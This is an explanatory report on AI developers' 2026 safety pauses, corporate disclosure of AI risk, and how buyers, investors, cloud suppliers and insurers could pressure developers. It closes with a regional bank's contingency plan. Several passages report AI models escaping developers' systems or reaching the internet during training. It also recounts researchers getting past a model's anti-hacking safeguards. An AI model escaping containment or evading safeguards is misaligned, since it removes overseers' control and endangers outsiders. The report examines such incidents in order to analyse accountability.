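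The experts worked mostly from public documents and press reports. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, so some low grades may partly reflect missing responses. An overall grade can also obscure a broken promise if the company did well on many smaller items. The same edition that gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, also urged the company to restore its pledge to pause.

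The index came out in July, too early to include any of the summer's pauses. A later edition could give credit for them, but it would have to decide whether a company that paused for 11 days after an escape should get a better grade than one that had no escape. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. Both scoring exercises are more useful for finding missing policies than for predicting which company will stop when it should.

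### Do the pauses show that commitments work?

An optimist can say that in 2026 two leading developers stopped valuable work for safety reasons during an intense race, which many people had thought impossible. A sceptic can reply that they stopped only after their models had attacked someone, and only for as long as they could do so without much loss. The order of events helps test both claims.

| Restraint in 2026 | What came first | Did a published promise require it? | Length |
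|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | Problems Anthropic found itself | No | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Break-in at Hugging Face, then signs that Astra was Critical | Partly | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | No | Several weeks |
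| OpenAI pauses training, September | A model reaching the internet during training | Partly | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal test results | Only in general terms | October release cancelled |

The sceptic is right that the three training pauses all followed incidents. But with the April freeze and the shelved model, the company acted on its own tests or monitoring before that particular problem had hurt anyone outside. Companies can evidently act on a warning when it is specific and comes from their own data.

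The record gives less support to the idea that commitments caused the restraint. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold clearly changed what a company did, and it mostly expanded a response that had already begun. Anthropic took its most burdensome precautions of the year without having promised to. In each case, senior people at the company believed the danger was real, and that belief seems to have mattered more than the commitments.

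The pauses were short, but that alone is weak evidence that the companies abandoned their commitments. A laboratory that closes to repair a leak can reasonably reopen once the leak is fixed. To show that a commitment failed, a sceptic would need a case in which the danger remained and the company resumed work because waiting had become too expensive. OpenAI's restart in October could turn out to be such a case if its repairs were inadequate, but there is no evidence yet that they were.

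However, the pauses were fairly easy for the companies. Both kept selling their existing models throughout, so they lost research time but very little revenue. They also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that can escape a company's systems can damage the company, expose its secrets and bring lawsuits. Shell raised its gas platform for similar reasons. None of the pauses required a developer to give up months of sales to prevent harm that would fall almost entirely on strangers.

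Anthropic withdrew the pledge that covered that situation. It has since argued that the world should have a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development together, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That may be a better arrangement than a promise by one company, but it doesn't exist yet.

A harder test may come soon, because Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about to meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. If it has a clear lead when that happens, the February policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had such a lead, when admitting to one would cost it the most money.

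## What can firms that buy, finance or supply AI do?

If a developer's own promises don't make it stop, its customers, investors and suppliers might, because it can't operate without their money and computers. They would first have to recognise the danger, which most large companies don't mention in public.

### What large companies say about AI risk

The MIT research group FutureTech published the broadest evidence on this, *Unmitigated?*, in October 2026. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Human reviewers then checked the result for each company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed, even if it described no response.

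Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The table compares some of the risks with expert judgements from the earlier Delphi study.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Among the five that experts judged most severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
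| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | Yes |
| Misalignment (AI acting against people's goals) | 2% | No |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose models. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The second figure understates what developers have said, because the researchers left out the technical documents that accompany each model, where developers usually discuss misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither had listed its shares.

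A company may be taking precautions even if it says nothing about AI risk. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some precaution and only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported precautions without acknowledging a risk. A bank may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers, and a food company has little reason to discuss the concentration of power. The researchers also collected nearly all the documents by February 2026, before that year's break-ins. In June they invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

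A statement also doesn't prove that a company has acted. Few companies explained which precaution addressed which risk, so outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a few common risks, plus those most relevant to its industry and its use of AI. A bank, for example, would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud and, if it used AI agents, the risk of agents interacting badly.

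Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. In one study, British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures. AI reporting would probably have less effect, because companies have no measure of their exposure to misalignment comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### What RAND recommends

In the RAND report *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) go further and recommend what businesses should do about transformative AI. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

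They suggest that smaller companies using AI start with an executive responsible for it, a list of where the company uses it, a ranking of those uses by risk, and a way for people to override it in important decisions. Developers, cloud companies and firms that use AI in high-risk settings should also have a separate AI risk team, a formal route for raising concerns and written safety cases. Buyers, investors and insurers should make safety a condition of their contracts and investments. Employers should plan for job losses and retrain staff.

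These early findings rest on informed opinion rather than a comparison of firms that did and didn't follow the advice. But firms have good reason not to wait for a law. The experts consulted for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) thought the US government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years.

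ISDUS's commentary *Beyond Regulation* objects that RAND relies too heavily on companies that use AI and on voluntary action. The objection is right about some dangers but not others. A bank can stop its own AI agent from emptying customers' accounts better than any regulator can, but it can't stop a developer's model from escaping during a test without influence over the developer.

### Who has leverage over a developer?

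| Firm | What it could require | How it could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Incident reports, results of outside tests, a right to leave | Take its business elsewhere |
| Investor | Safety conditions on new money, a board risk committee | Vote, sell its shares or refuse to invest more |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Safeguards or outside evaluation before it provides capacity | Delay or withdraw the capacity |
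| Insurer | Particular precautions | Raise the price or refuse cover |

Individual buyers have very little leverage. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, losing a customer that spends $10 million a year would cut its revenue by about 0.02%.

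Anthropic's 250 largest customers spend at least $2.5 billion a year. Their contracts could all let them leave without penalty if an outside evaluator found that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework. Anthropic would then risk losing slightly more revenue than the $2.1 billion that the company in the release example gained by breaking its promise to delay. The deterrent would be weaker than this suggests, because lost revenue isn't all lost profit and many customers would stay. Still, the clause would create a financial penalty for breaking the framework, which currently carries almost none.

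Amazon, Google and Microsoft could introduce the clause much faster than 250 separate buyers could. Customers who bought Claude through their cloud services accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. But the clause would give those customers another reason to leave, and the cloud companies would lose the fee they keep from each sale if they did.

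Investors have less influence over Anthropic than the size of their stakes suggests. After the November share offering, Amazon held 34% of Anthropic's non-voting stock and Alphabet, Google's parent company, held 32%, according to Financial Express (2026). These stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offer price, but neither company can use its stake to elect a director. Public investors can vote, but the founders can outvote them.

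An investor's best chance to set conditions is before it hands over the money. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and those could include safety. But $15 billion is only about 7% of what Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments after its share offering. A safety condition would have mattered far more in 2023, when Anthropic was small and Amazon first invested. Investors who want to influence the next generation of developers should set their terms early.

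### Suppliers of computing power

Suppliers have the most direct control. A chipmaker can refuse new orders but usually can't switch off chips it has already delivered, while a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to the chips it rents out.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic urgently needed more computing power. It had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold, but they were growing at an annual rate of eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, leased it a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Musk wrote that he had agreed to the lease after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they make Claude safe.

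Musk also wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that, according to SpaceX's regulatory filing, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. That notice period is too long to stop a dangerous training run that finishes next week, but the threat of losing computing power could still influence a developer that is short of chips.

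SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month if it ended the lease and found no other customer. It also owns xAI, a competing developer, so it could use the chips to train its own models. Taking them away from Anthropic might then move the danger to xAI without reducing it, and Musk would be judging the safety of a rival. A better contract would have an outside evaluator decide whether the developer had broken a stated rule, and would bar the supplier from giving the chips to a less careful developer.

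Amazon and Google have similar conflicts of interest. Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They could slow a competitor by withholding computing capacity, but they would also lose fees and reduce the value of their shares in Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that such conflicts could "adversely affect our access to compute".

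Suppliers could also make it less expensive for developers to pause. Anthropic has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.7 billion over a three-month pause. Amazon could let Anthropic postpone those payments during a pause that an outside evaluator had confirmed was for safety. When chips are scarce, Amazon would lose little because it could rent the idle ones to another customer, as long as that customer wasn't a developer racing to catch up.

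Few suppliers will voluntarily offer terms that their competitors don't. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends that the government attach basic safety and security conditions to its approvals of AI infrastructure. These conditions would apply to every supplier that needed approval, so a careful supplier wouldn't lose business to less careful ones.

Insurers have more influence over firms that use AI than over those that develop it, because they cover so little of what a developer could lose. A regional bank, for example, can't easily operate without cyber insurance. Its insurer could require a person to approve large transfers, and could charge more or refuse to pay claims if the bank let an AI agent make them without approval.

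### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest example of Amazon influencing Anthropic's safeguards came through its research, not its shares or data centres. Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards against hacking in Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, and got the model to identify flaws in software. Their report reached the US government, and Reuters reported that Amazon had also raised its concerns with policymakers, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*.

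On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

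Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The gain in safety was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, although it had an interest in that conclusion. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it competes with Anthropic but also sells Anthropic's models and had tens of billions of dollars invested in the company.

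The suspension showed customers in practice what happens when a model disappears. *Grounded*, by aicentral, reports that by 9:59 that evening, software that tried to use Fable 5 got an error message pointing to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, after 19 days, but customers who used it through other companies' clouds had to wait longer. The restored service was also slightly different, because the new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

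This was an easy test because Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A company whose backup was Opus 4.8 would have had no backup if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

### A plan for a regional bank

Many companies are poorly prepared to govern autonomous agents. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature system for doing so (Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

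A hypothetical regional bank with 400,000 customers puts its chief operating officer in charge of a plan. She asks every department and software vendor which AI models they use, what each model can do without approval, and how long the bank could manage without it. She learns that a model reviews 3,000 suspicious payments a day, an agent approves loans of up to $10,000, a chatbot answers customers, and programmers use a coding assistant. She also learns that the bank's fraud review and the vendor that checks new customers' identity documents rely on the same developer, so a suspension of that developer's service would stop both.

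The bank could do without the chatbot for a month but couldn't leave suspicious payments unreviewed for a day, so she plans for the fraud review first. She then writes four scenarios and gets the board to approve a response to each.

| Scenario | Warning sign | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or government switches off the bank's main model for three weeks | Requests fail for 15 minutes | Move the fraud review to staff and a second supplier; stop the loan agent |
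| Criminals use AI to find an unknown flaw and lock the bank's records | A developer announces a large advance in hacking ability, or a software maker issues an urgent repair | Install urgent repairs within 48 hours, even if online banking has to close overnight |
| An update makes the loan agent approve bad loans | Staff find at least five errors in a weekly check of 200 decisions | Return all approvals to staff until they find the cause |
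| AI replaces many of the region's office jobs | Salaries paid into customers' accounts fall by 5% in a quarter | Stop making long loans on office buildings; offer struggling borrowers lower payments |

The warning signs must be things that someone at the bank can observe. Some dangers come with little notice, as the Fable 5 order did, so the first response starts only when the model fails. The bank would sometimes have longer to act. OpenAI, for example, first warned about Astra more than three weeks before the formal rating, which would have given the bank time to bring forward its repairs.

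Stopping the loan agent when staff find five errors in a week is a compromise. If the agent normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, staff will reach that limit in about 5% of weeks, which means two or three false alarms a year. If the error rate rises to 4%, they will reach it in the first week about 90% of the time. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but interrupt the bank more often, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

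The manual fallback needs enough staff to be usable. The bank's 12 fraud reviewers can each check 40 payments a day, or 480 in total, far fewer than the 3,000 suspicious ones. But only about 400 of those exceed $5,000. If the bank lost both suppliers, the reviewers could check these 400 while simple rules approved or blocked the rest.

Keeping the reviewers costs $1 million a year. If they would cut the losses in a three-week suspension from $15 million to $3 million, they are worth keeping when the chance of a suspension is above about 8% a year ($1 million ÷ $12 million saved). This calculation leaves out the mistakes they catch in ordinary weeks.

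The bank also avoids steps it couldn't reverse. It keeps a daily copy of every account balance on a system with no connection to its network, because losing the only record of who owns what could be permanent. It lets AI prepare transfers to new recipients, but a person has to release them, since the bank may be unable to recover the money. It turns down a discounted five-year contract that would forbid it to use a second supplier.

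A firm's chief operating officer can run a drill once a quarter by switching off the main AI model for a day. The first drill may well reveal something nobody had written down, such as both suppliers renting computers in the same data centre.

### Whom does the plan protect?

The plan mostly protects the bank and its customers. Jackson argues that such preparation can be a competitive advantage, because a firm's success over time depends on the benefits of AI minus the losses from its accidents. A firm that adopts AI later but recovers from accidents faster could end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

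Jackson also expects AI accidents to spread between firms, so a company that contains an accident protects others. If the bank keeps processing payments during an attack, local employers can still pay their staff. But the plan doesn't make a developer's model less likely to help someone design a virus.

A fallback can make it easier to switch off a dangerous model, though. A government or developer will hesitate to suspend a model if banks and hospitals would stop working without it. If 1,000 firms each reduced their losses by $12 million, as the bank would, a three-week suspension would cost the economy $12 billion less. This works only if the firms have different fallbacks, because a single second supplier may not have enough capacity for all of them.

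The bank's use of a second supplier could also increase the wider risk. If a developer voluntarily withdrew a model because of a safety problem, and its customers switched to a less careful rival and never returned, the developer would lose business for being careful. To avoid this, the bank could promise in its contract to return after any pause that an outside evaluator confirmed was for safety. One regional bank's promise would make little difference to a developer, but the same promise from the developer's 250 largest customers would give it less reason to fear a pause.
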